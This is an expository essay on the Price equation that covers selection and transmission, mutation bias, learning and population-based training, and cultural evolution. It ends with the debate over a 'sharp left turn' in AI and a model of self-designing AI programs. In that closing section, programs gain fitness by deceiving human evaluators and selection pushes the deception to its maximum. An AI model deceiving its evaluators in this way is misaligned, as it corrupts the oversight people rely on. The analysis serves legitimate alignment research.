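The basic graph also excludes environments that affect parents and offspring alike. Suppose two plants are both 1 metre tall. One grows on rich soil and leaves three offspring, which reach 1.2 metres on the same soil. The other grows on poor soil and leaves one, which reaches 0.8 metres. Average height rises by 0.1 metres. The selection term and the plain average of the changes are both zero, so the whole rise is directed change. But the first plant's success didn't make its offspring taller, since the soil caused both its success and their height.

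Covariance of this kind is what Heywood (2005), in *An Exact Form of the Breeder's Equation*, calls a *spurious response to selection*. Parental fitness covaries with the offspring's character in a way that the parents' own character doesn't predict. Heywood divides the total change exactly into five components:

- the linear response to selection, S·h²;
- *constitutive* transmission bias, which doesn't depend on selection;
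- two kinds of *induced* transmission bias, which do depend on it;
- the spurious response.

All five components are generally non-zero in populations with ordinary Mendelian inheritance. The causes include sexual reproduction, inbreeding, interactions between genes, and environmental influences that affect several traits together. The relative sizes of the components depend on whether the units are genes, individuals or mated pairs.

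The division also has two versions, because we can measure heritability before or after selection. Heywood considers measuring it after selection more consistent with Darwinian evolution, since the response depends on how the selected parents reproduce. Both versions are exact, so exactness doesn't determine which one to use.

### Mutation as a natural experiment

A causal reading may be easier to justify for mutation. Iacovacci argues that each mutation is a natural experiment in which the mutant offspring is the treated subject and its parent is the control. In a haploid, asexual population, the two share the same environment and genes apart from the mutation, so the difference in their fitness, measured over the same period, is the mutation's effect. Averages of these effects make up τ, so the transmission term E(wτ) measures mutation's effect on mean fitness.

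This interpretation needs four assumptions from the statistics of causal inference:

- One individual's mutation doesn't affect another's fitness, and each kind of mutation has a single, well-defined effect in a given type.
- A mutant's observed fitness is the fitness it has with that mutation, which is true by definition.
- Whether a mutation occurs is independent of the fitness that the offspring would have with or without it, after we allow for known influences.
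- Every kind of parent has some chance of producing a mutant and some chance of not producing one.

Whether the first assumption holds depends on how fitness is defined. It can hold if fitness is an individual's chance of surviving to adulthood, but not if fitness includes effects on relatives or depends on how common the other types are.

The third assumption is that a mutation's probability doesn't depend on its consequences. Iacovacci argues that ordinary copying errors meet this condition, because the enzymes that copy and repair DNA have no information about how a mistake will affect the organism. Mutation rates can still vary between sites. In many organisms, the rate is 10 to 50 times the average where the DNA letter C comes just before G. We can allow for this by comparing mutations at similar sites.

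Uneven mutation rates also cause arrival bias, and they can affect the average usefulness of mutations. The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* reports that beneficial mutations were up to ten times rarer in strains of *E. coli* whose natural mutation bias had been exaggerated.

Stress is a more serious problem, because it can raise a bacterium's mutation rate ten- to a hundredfold while lowering its fitness. Suppose half the cells in a culture are healthy, with a fitness of 1 and a mutation rate of 1%, and half are stressed, with a fitness of 0.5 and a mutation rate of 10%. Offspring stay in the same condition as their parents. Even if mutations have no effect, the mutants' average fitness is about 0.58 and that of the other offspring about 0.84, because most mutants come from stressed cells. Iacovacci's remedy is to compare cells only with others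 in the same condition.

Stress also produces a directed part. If each mutation lowers some other trait by 0.1, the average change is −0.001 for the offspring of healthy cells and −0.01 for those of stressed cells. Dividing by w̄ gives an indifferent part of −0.0055 and a directed part of +0.0015, for a total of −0.004. Mutation is correlated with success here because failing cells mutate more often, even though being useful doesn't make any mutation more likely.

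Iacovacci's argument is compatible with Okasha and Otsuka's because it adds causal assumptions to the equation instead of trying to extract causes from it. A model with known mutation probabilities also solves the problem of the childless parents, since it specifies what their offspring would have been like on average. But Iacovacci limits the theory to haploid, asexual populations in stable environments and treats each generation as a separate experiment. Extending it to recombination and changing environments would require further work.

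### Does the identity need a model?

Price's *regression form* writes the selection term as βVar(p), where p is the dose of a gene and β is the slope of a straight line fitted to fitness. We could fit a curve instead. Every model with at least a constant and a linear term has a similar equation, and all of these equations are identities. In *The Generalized Price Equation*, van Veelen (2024) argues that each equation has a meaningful interpretation only if its model generated the data. This objection applies before we ask about causes.

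Suppose doses of 0, 1/2 and 1 are equally common and the corresponding fitnesses are 1, 2 and 1. The straight line fitted to these points has a slope of zero, as if the gene had no effect. The curve w = 1 + 4p − 4p² fits perfectly and shows that an intermediate dose is best. Both equations correctly give no change in the average dose. But if the individuals with a dose of 1 disappear, the slope of the line rises to 2 while the curve stays the same, so the slope is not a stable property of the gene.

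Even the correct model can be uninformative when there are too few individuals. In an example from van Veelen, one individual has a gene and two offspring, and the other has neither. The slope is 2, but two individuals can't give a reliable estimate of the gene's effect, even if they are the entire population. Likewise, a doctor estimating the chance that a child with a rare genetic disorder will survive may have too few cases, even with records of everyone who has ever had the disorder.

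In a 2012 article, Frank answers earlier criticism of this kind. Van Veelen and colleagues compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one goal more than the opponent, which is always correct but no help. Frank accepts the word "tautology" but argues that much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in different ways. An analysis of variance also divides a total into parts, and people use it because the parts can be informative. In his view, the critics confuse a general theory with models of particular cases, to which anyone can add assumptions.

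Frank also argues that the covariance completely describes selection's effect on an average, even if fitness depends non-linearly on the character. The example supports him, since the covariance is zero and the average dose doesn't change. Frank and van Veelen can both be right, because Frank defends the covariance as a description of what happened, whereas van Veelen objects to treating the slope as a description of how the gene works. Okasha and Otsuka similarly advise treating such statistics as estimates within a model chosen in advance, because evidence can then count against the model.

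### Slopes in the force–metric–bias law

All of van Veelen's equations have the same transmission term, E(wΔp), because the choice of model affects only the form of the selection term. But Frank's law also describes the directed part of transmission with a slope, β, so the objection applies to that part too.

Suppose that three equally common parameter vectors change by −1, 0 and +1 and have relative fitnesses of 0.5, 2 and 0.5. The slope β and the average change γ are both zero, so the law gives no bias, even though the unchanged vector left four times as many copies as either of the others. A covariance of zero rules out only a linear relation, so change without a directed part can still be related to fitness.

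Frank presents the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so a poor fit can't refute it. But a poor fit can make the slopes useless for predicting what would happen under other conditions.

With only one vector, there is no set of changes from which to estimate β, which is why we could move momentum between Cβ and γ by rewriting it. The force f is the slope of a known performance function, so van Veelen's question becomes how far a straight line remains accurate. With U = −θ²/2 and θ = 1, a step of −0.1 should raise performance by 0.1 according to the slope, and it actually raises it by 0.095. A step of −2.5 should raise performance by 2.5 but lowers it by 0.625. Δθ = Mf holds exactly in both cases, so we can't tell from the formula that the second step was too long.

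### Does mutation spare important genes?

A dispute about thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small flowering plant, shows how hard it is to establish that mutation is not random with respect to fitness. In *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana* (2022), Monroe, Srikant and colleagues claimed that mutations occur less often where they would do the most harm.

To find mutations before selection could remove them, the researchers reanalysed 107 plant lines, each continued from a single seed per generation for 24 generations. They then studied several smaller data sets and 400 new lines from eight founders. They counted both inherited mutations and those that arose in a plant's own tissues. Mutations were 58% less frequent inside genes than in nearby DNA. In essential genes, the rate was 37% lower according to the main text, but two-thirds lower according to the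 abstract.

The pattern also appeared in introns, the parts of genes that don't encode protein. Selection on introns is weaker, so Monroe and colleagues took this as evidence that selection hadn't produced the pattern. They proposed that certain chemical marks, more common on essential genes, attract DNA repair proteins. They compared the result to loaded dice that seldom land on low numbers, which stand for harmful mutations.

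According to the review *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria*, critics found that many of the supposed mutations were sequencing errors, which were more common in the regions that appeared more mutable. In their *Author Correction* (2023), Monroe, Srikant and colleagues acknowledged that their software had mistakenly used the same DNA reads twice in one data set, from 64 leaves, so an apparent mutation seen only once could look confirmed. They maintained that errors alone couldn't explain the distribution of mutations in that data set, and they didn't change their other results.

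Critics also questioned the evidence from natural populations. Monroe and colleagues had used Tajima's D, a statistic that usually becomes more negative when a larger share of genetic variants are rare. They found that D was less negative inside genes, which they argued should result from a low mutation rate, whereas selection against harmful mutations should make it more negative.

Charlesworth and Jensen (2022), in *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana*, showed that selection can produce the same pattern. In their model, the mutation rate is equal everywhere, but strong selection acts on 55% of the sites inside genes. Variants at those sites are so rare that they hardly appear in a sample, so D can be less negative inside genes than outside. Their result removes a reason to infer a lower mutation rate inside genes but doesn't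 show that the rates are equal. They didn't reassess the experiments on mutation itself.

They also questioned whether a lower mutation rate could evolve in this way, because selection for further reductions is very weak in present-day species. Monroe and colleagues had argued that selection could be strong enough if one repair mechanism protected many genes at once. They estimated that the essential genes with the relevant mark contain three times the minimum length of DNA needed for this.

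Even if important genes mutate less often, their mutations needn't be more likely to be useful. Charlesworth and Jensen point out that uneven mutation rates don't make a mutation more likely to occur when selection would favour it, and they find it unclear how the proposed bias could raise the share of beneficial mutations. A lower mutation rate in an important gene reduces the number of beneficial mutations in that gene as well as harmful ones.

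The bias would also fall outside the directed part of the transmission term if the units were whole plants. Suppose a mutation lowers fitness by 0.1 in a plant's important genes and by 0.01 in its other genes. If 1% of offspring have a mutation in the important genes and 1% have one in the others, the average loss of fitness is 0.0011. If the rates are instead 0.6% in the important genes and 1.4% in the others, the total number of mutations is the same, but the average loss falls to 0.00074.

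This saving comes from a covariance between mutation rate and harm across the genes *within* a plant. If all plants have the same bias, Δz is equally small for all of them, so Cov(w, Δz) is zero and the saving appears in the indifferent part, E(Δz).

To detect a directed part, we would need to know whether mutation differs between plants with many offspring and plants with few. Lines continued from a single seed can't show this, because every parent in them has the same fitness. An experiment would have to let parents reproduce at different rates, count each parent's offspring, and sequence them before selection removed any.

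## Where does learning within a lifetime appear?

If animals or neural networks pass on what they learned during life or training, the transmission term includes that learning. If they pass on only what they started with, learning can still affect the population's average, but only by changing which of them leave more copies.

### Expanding the equation by levels

We can apply the Price equation inside its own transmission term. Let g stand for a group and j for one of its members. With groups as the units,

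w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w_g, z_g) + E(w_gΔz_g)

where w_g and z_g are the group's average fitness and character. The product w_gΔz_g has the same form as the left-hand side, so it has a Price equation of its own:

w_gΔz_g = Cov_g(w_j, z_j) + E_g(w_jΔz_j)

Here Cov_g and E_g cover only the members of group g. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

**w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w_g, z_g) + E[Cov_g(w_j, z_j)] + E[E_g(w_jΔz_j)]**

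The three parts are selection between groups, selection within groups, and change in the members themselves.

The Price equation can describe a single learner as well as a group. Suppose an animal uses two ways of finding food equally often, one yielding 1 item an hour and the other 3. If it then repeats each method in proportion to its yield, it comes to use the better one three quarters of the time, and its average yield rises from 2 items an hour to 2.5. This is selection when the methods are the units, but when animals are the units it is a change within one animal, which enters the transmission term if the animal's young forage the way their parent learned to.

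A network that learns by gradient descent is a population of one, so its inner equation has no selection term. Frank writes the change within the network as a sum over its learning steps, so one Δz can contain thousands of gradient steps.

### Copying trained networks

Suppose four networks have parameter values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and higher values are better. An engineer makes two copies of each of the best two networks and discards the rest. Gradient training then raises each copy's value by 0.5.

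| Starting value z | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies w | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Value of each copy after training | – | – | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The mean rises from 2.5 to 4. Copying alone would have raised it to 3.5, so selection accounts for 1.0 of the increase. The other 0.5 comes from gradient learning, which appears in the equation's transmission term.

*Population-based training* works similarly. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), several networks train side by side, each with its own *hyperparameters*, the settings that control learning, such as the step size. From time to time, a weak network copies the parameters and hyperparameters of a stronger one in an "exploit" step. An "explore" step then alters the copied hyperparameters, for example at random. The engineer in our example uses a version of *truncation selection*, which *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters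 on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL* (2021) describes as replacing the weakest networks with randomly chosen members of the best group.

What the transmission term contains depends on which part of the network we measure. If z is a parameter, the term includes the changes made by gradient learning. If z is the step size, gradient learning does not change it, so the term contains only the random changes made in the explore step. If these changes are as likely to raise the step size by 20% as to lower it by 20%, their expected contribution is zero.

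It also matters when we measure the networks' values. In practice, the engineer trains the networks before comparing them. Suppose training improves the first of our four networks by 3.5 and the others by 0.5. Their values are then 4.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and the engineer copies the first and the last.

| Counting | Selection | Transmission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, from before training to after copying | 0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
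| Twice, after training and again after copying | +0.75 | +1.25 | +2.0 |

If we count once, the selection term is zero, because the copied networks started at 1 and 4, and their average equals the whole group's. But the engineer's choice between networks added 0.75 to the mean. The single count puts this gain in the transmission term as directed change, the part of that term correlated with success.

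Selection on current performance can be short-sighted. Population-based training selects this way, so it can end up with worse networks than a good hand-tuned schedule would produce. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that such schedules often keep the step size high for much of training and reduce it late.

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) also applies the method to language models, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model learns from attempts that can be checked automatically. The procedure periodically tests several models on a validation set, duplicates the best, perturbs the copies' hyperparameters and stops training the worst. On reasoning problems and tasks that require software tools, it produced stronger models than groups of independent learners with the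 same total computing power. It also recovered from poor initial hyperparameters. Because the independent learners trained too, gradient learning alone can't explain the difference.

Learners can also pass on part of what they learn. Frank's example is the look-ahead optimizer, which stores one parameter vector, trains a copy of it for several steps, and then moves the stored vector towards the trained copy. In our earlier example, ten gradient steps took a vector from 1 to about 0.349. If the stored vector starts at 1 and moves halfway towards such a copy, it ends at about 0.674, and the next round starts there. The stored vector's Δz therefore includes half of the learning.

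### Learning that isn't passed on

In most animals, learning doesn't change the genes. If z is a property of the genes, what a parent learns doesn't contribute to Δz. It can still affect how many offspring the parent has, and therefore the selection term.

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning could guide evolution in this way, which biologists now call the *Baldwin effect*. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated it with a simulation. Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network improves its fitness only if all 20 are right. A separate gene controls each connection and has three alleles:

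- 1, which makes the connection;
- 0, which leaves it out;
- ?, which installs a switch that learning can open or close.

The learning is deliberately crude. On each trial, the organism sets all its switches at random. If it finds the one good network, it keeps those settings; if not, it tries again.

There are 2²⁰ possible networks, or about a million, and all but one are equally bad, so without learning, selection can't favour an organism that is nearly right over one that is completely wrong. The simulated search never solved the problem without learning, but a typical run with learning solved it after producing far fewer than a million organisms.

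To see why, suppose that an organism gets 1,000 trials and that all the genes that aren't switches are correct.

| Correct fixed genes | Switches | Chance of success per trial | Chance of success in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 22% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% |
| 12 | 8 | 1 in 256 | 98% |
| 16 | 4 | 1 in 16 | Almost 100% |

Each additional correct gene makes the good network easier to find, so selection can now favour each one. Houghton, in a commentary on the paper, writes that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. The advantage of each further gene shrinks when few switches remain, because an organism with four switches almost always finds the good network. Hinton and Nowlan found very little selection in favour of fixing the last few connections genetically.

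Let z be the number of correct fixed genes, and suppose that half of a population has 10 and the other half has 12. If an organism has two offspring when it finds the good network and one otherwise, average fitness is 1.62 in the first half and 1.98 in the second. Selection then raises the mean of z by 0.1 in a generation. If nobody could learn, everyone would have a fitness of 1 and the selection term would be zero. Learning does not contribute to the transmission term.

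This would change if z were the number of correct connections in the organism's brain. A parent with ten correct genes and ten switches has 20 correct connections after successful learning. Its newborn offspring, with the same genes and random switch settings, has 15 on average. If we compare the trained parent with its newborn offspring, Δz is −5, because the offspring has to start learning again. If we compare them both as adults, the offspring has had time to relearn, and most or all of the loss disappears.

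Learning also protects good combinations of genes from recombination. Suppose an organism with all 20 correct genes mates with one that has 10 correct and 10 incorrect, and each gene is equally likely to come from either parent. Only 1 in 1,024 of their offspring inherits all 20 correct genes. If the mate has 10 switches instead of 10 incorrect genes, the offspring have five switches on average, and five switches take about 32 trials to set correctly. In the simulation, a good genotype was expected to have fewer than one good offspring without learning and more than one with it.

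Hinton and Nowlan call their example extreme and unrealistic. It assumes that an organism can recognize the good network when it finds it. They also acknowledge that the Baldwin effect matters only where evolution would have difficulty searching without learning. If fitness already rises smoothly towards the best genotype, partial solutions are valuable even without learning.

Hinton and Nowlan point out an obstacle to writing learned settings directly into the genes, even though that would seem more efficient. Where genes affect the brain indirectly, the organism would have to work out which genetic changes would reproduce what it had learned. Population-based training avoids this problem because the learned parameters are a list of numbers, which a computer can copy directly.

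### Learning a starting point

Some methods of *meta-learning*, or learning to learn, make the same division between what a learner starts with and what it acquires. Frank describes one by Fernando and colleagues in which each network inherits its initial parameters and learning rate. The network then trains for a fixed number of gradient steps, and its final performance determines how much it contributes to the next generation. The next generation inherits only those initial values, so training affects only the selection term, as learning does in Hinton and Nowlan's organisms.

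*Model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML) does the same for a single vector of initial parameters. An inner loop trains a copy of the vector on a task. An outer loop then calculates how the copy's final performance depends on the initial vector, adjusts that vector and discards the copy.

Suppose two tasks are equally common and have best parameter values of 2 and 4. On each task, performance falls by half the squared distance from the best value. The initial value is 0. Ten inner steps with a step size of 0.1 take the copy to about 1.30 on the first task and 2.61 on the second. Averaged over the tasks, the slope of final performance with respect to the initial value is about 0.36. One outer step with a step size of 1 therefore moves the initial value to about 0.36, and further outer steps move it towards 3, from which both tasks are equally easy to learn.

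Because there is only one initial vector, the whole outer step is transmission. That step still doesn't include the inner learning, since neither 1.30 nor 2.61 is passed on. The transmission term can therefore account for all of the change even when the results of learning within a lifetime are not passed on.

### Culture

People pass on some of what they learn. If z is a skill or an idea instead of a gene, the transmission term can include learning by the person who had it first or by the person who copies it.

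We then have to decide who counts as an ancestor. Suppose Anna builds boats of quality 4 and Ben builds boats of quality 2. Anna has three apprentices and Ben has one. Each apprentice learns to match the teacher and then finds an improvement worth 0.5, so the average quality rises from 3 among the teachers to 4 among the apprentices. Suppose also that all four apprentices are Ben's children and that Anna has none.

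| Ancestor | Selection | Transmission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Biological parent | −1 | +2 | +1 |

If we count teachers as the ancestors, the selection term reflects Anna's popularity and the transmission term reflects the apprentices' improvements. If we count parents instead, selection favours Ben's worse boats, and the transmission term must include everything his children learned from Anna.

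*Cultural Transmission and the Evolution of Human Behaviour* (El Mouden and colleagues, 2014) uses the Price equation to define a *cultural fitness* distinct from genetic fitness. Success as a teacher and success as a parent can differ, as with Anna and Ben. Where cultural and genetic fitness conflict, El Mouden and colleagues expect genetic selection to make people less susceptible to cultural traits that reduce their reproduction.

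If Anna and Ben each have one apprentice, selection by teaching is zero, but boats still improve through transmission alone, by 0.5 points per generation or 5 points over ten generations. In *Selection, Adaptation, Inheritance and Design in Human Culture*, Nettle (2020) argues that cultural traits that look well designed may owe more to this kind of change than to selection. Copying by people differs from mutation because people can look for improvements as they copy, so the transmission term can be a source of adaptation.

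### Is human evolution a guide to AI training?

This difference between genes and culture matters in a debate about AI. Some researchers expect a *sharp left turn*, in which AI systems suddenly become much more capable across many domains and the methods for keeping them aligned with human aims fail. As a precedent, they cite human brains, which evolved slowly but then gained abilities far faster than evolution could add them. Gradient descent might similarly create something inside an AI system that learns much faster than gradient descent does.

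Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the jump in human capabilities had a cause that doesn't apply to AI training. Animals learn throughout their lives, but in his account they lose all of that learning when they die and pass on only genetic changes. Human culture removed this bottleneck by letting learning accumulate across generations.

His estimate of the effect starts with a brain that makes two updates per second. In a generation of 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. (This treats an update in one brain as equal to a generation of selection on a whole population. Pope thinks the brain's update is probably the better of the two, but a count of updates can't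 establish that.)

Pope adds that AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, in which each step builds on the last. They don't run billions of learning steps, delete the result and then make one small adjustment to the starting point. He notes that MAML used 10 to 40 times as much computing power in its inner loop as in its outer loop, far less than a billion times, and that later work got about the same performance with almost none of the inner-loop computation. Since AI training doesn't discard a comparable amount of learning that could instead be kept, he concludes that human evolution gives us no reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

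Whether AI training keeps what it learns depends on what counts as one step. Within a training run, every update carries over to the next. From one model to its successor, much of the learning may be lost, and Pope acknowledges that developers train each new model from scratch. He replies that each leading model uses far more computing power than the one before. If each used ten times as much, for example, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest, so reusing their work perfectly would help, but not by a factor of thousands.

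*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one development in human history doesn't justify ignoring evolution altogether. By that standard, it argues, we would have to discard most arguments from past cases, since the mechanism is rarely identical. Critics have also challenged Pope's comparison of evolution to a car company that uses land mines as hubcaps, where other manufacturers can learn nothing about their own cars from the explosions. A comment on the response defends the analogy by arguing that two situations can look alike and still have completely different causal structures.

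The objection refutes Pope's strongest statement, that there is no reason to refer to evolution at all when forecasting AI progress. It doesn't refute his narrower claim that if the human jump came from keeping learning that had previously been discarded, we can't use it to predict a jump in a process that discards little.

But the history behind the narrower claim is also uncertain. The young of many species imitate their parents, so death doesn't erase everything other animals learn, and the opening of a channel between generations can't fully explain human culture. How much is lost in transmission may matter more. Suppose each generation discovers ten new skills and then passes on half of all the skills it has. The number passed on settles at 10. If each generation passes on 99%, it settles at 990. Both populations learn equally fast, so the difference comes entirely from losses in transmission.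 If a modest improvement in copying set off the human jump, we would need to know whether AI development has a similar threshold.

In the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, one reader argued that the language models of the time lacked *autonomous learning*. The reader gave the example of a group of mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper, who would know more mathematics after a month without any new data. A language model that could permanently improve itself in this way might quickly become much more capable. Another commenter replied that this would be a large algorithmic improvement, and saw no reason to expect it to arrive more suddenly than others. According to Xu and colleagues, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards produced reasoning models. These models learn from their own attempts, but the method needs tasks with checkable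 answers, so it isn't yet the open-ended learning that the first commenter had in mind.

Another reader accepted Pope's account of human culture but suggested AI could get its own "boost from culture". Everything already on the internet might suddenly become much more useful to a model once it understands enough to tell good information from bad and to build one insight on another.

Pope thinks a fast takeoff could happen in two other ways, through AI systems contributing to AI research or through their seeking out training data that gives them new abilities. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human transition and easier to study in advance. The first would also change what the transmission term contains, because AI systems would be designing their own successors.

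### AI systems that design their successors

Harris (2026) models this process in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. He starts from the standard biological model, derives its Price equation, and calls the equation's second term the "mutation term". He then replaces random mutation with design.

In his model, each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities. The possible programs form an infinite branching tree, so no line of descent returns to an earlier program. People control a program's fitness, which is the amount of computing power they allocate to its descendants, but they don't control which successors it designs.

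For fitness, the second term now measures the effect of design instead of mutation, and good design can make it positive. But design doesn't automatically produce directed change, meaning change that correlates with success. If two programs have fitnesses of 1 and 2 and both design successors that are better by 0.5, the term is 0.5, and all of it is indifferent change. If only the fitter program designs better successors, with an improvement of 1, the term is 0.67, of which 0.17 is directed.

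Design doesn't guarantee improvement either. In Harris's simplest example, each program has exactly one possible successor. There is never more than one type of program, so the selection term is zero and the second term contains the whole change. Nothing in the model prevents fitness from falling towards zero.

A second example shows the opposite extreme. The first program has a fitness of 1, and every program is equally likely to design a better or a worse successor. The change in fitness is 0.5 in the first generation and halves in each later one. The expected second term is always zero, yet mean fitness, which is still 1 after one generation, rises to 1.25 and 1.45 in the next two and approaches 2. Selection produces all of this improvement by acting on the variation that design supplies.

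A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do. Harris measures this with a *lineage exponent*, the long-run average growth of a program's line per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. Starting from equal numbers, A's line makes up 57% of the population after one generation, 47% after two and 3% after ten. Selection favours A in the first generation because it depends only on A's own fitness, not on that of its descendants. Population-based training can similarly favour a step size that works well only for a while.

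To guarantee that fitness rises, Harris adds a condition called *η-locking*. (This η is a probability, not a step size.) Every program must have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which produces only copies with the same fitness. Suppose the first program has a fitness of 2, η is 10%, and the other 90% of its successors and all their descendants have a fitness of 0.5.

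| Generation | Share of locked copies of the first program | Mean fitness | Selection | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.65 | 0 | −1.35 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.96 | +0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 64% | 1.46 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 88% | 1.82 | +0.36 | 0 |
| 5 | 97% | 1.95 | +0.13 | 0 |

Bad design causes a large loss of fitness in the first generation, and selection then restores it by multiplying the locked copies. Without the locked copies, mean fitness would stay at 0.5.

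Harris proves that with η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, mean fitness approaches the highest value that any line of descent can reach, and almost the whole population eventually consists of locked copies. Fitness differences then vanish, so the selection term goes to zero. Mean fitness also stops changing, so the transmission term must go to zero too. In a mutation–selection balance, by contrast, both terms stay nonzero and cancel in every generation.

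A weaker condition requires only that each program has some minimum probability, again called η, of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. Mean fitness can then fluctuate forever, but its long-run geometric average is at least η times the highest reachable value. If fitness has no upper limit, large numbers of very unfit programs can reappear even with locking.

High fitness is good for people only if they allocate computing power to the right programs. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. If the two parts evolve independently, η-locking and limited fitness drive both to their maximum. For example, if capability can contribute up to 3 and deception up to 1, mean fitness approaches 4, with deception contributing its full 1.

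Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving people. Even then, average fitness might be the wrong measure to watch, because a population close to its maximum fitness could still be dangerous if a single badly misaligned program could cause a catastrophe.

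These results are theorems about a simplified model, and Harris presents his conclusions for AI as provisional. The model's programs don't communicate, merge their code or reuse parts of earlier systems, and they don't change how they design successors in response to other programs or to people. Locking is also a strong requirement, because the copies must permanently stop redesigning themselves. A developer could keep old versions running, but a competitor that kept redesigning its systems might find a fitter program that the locked copies could never become.
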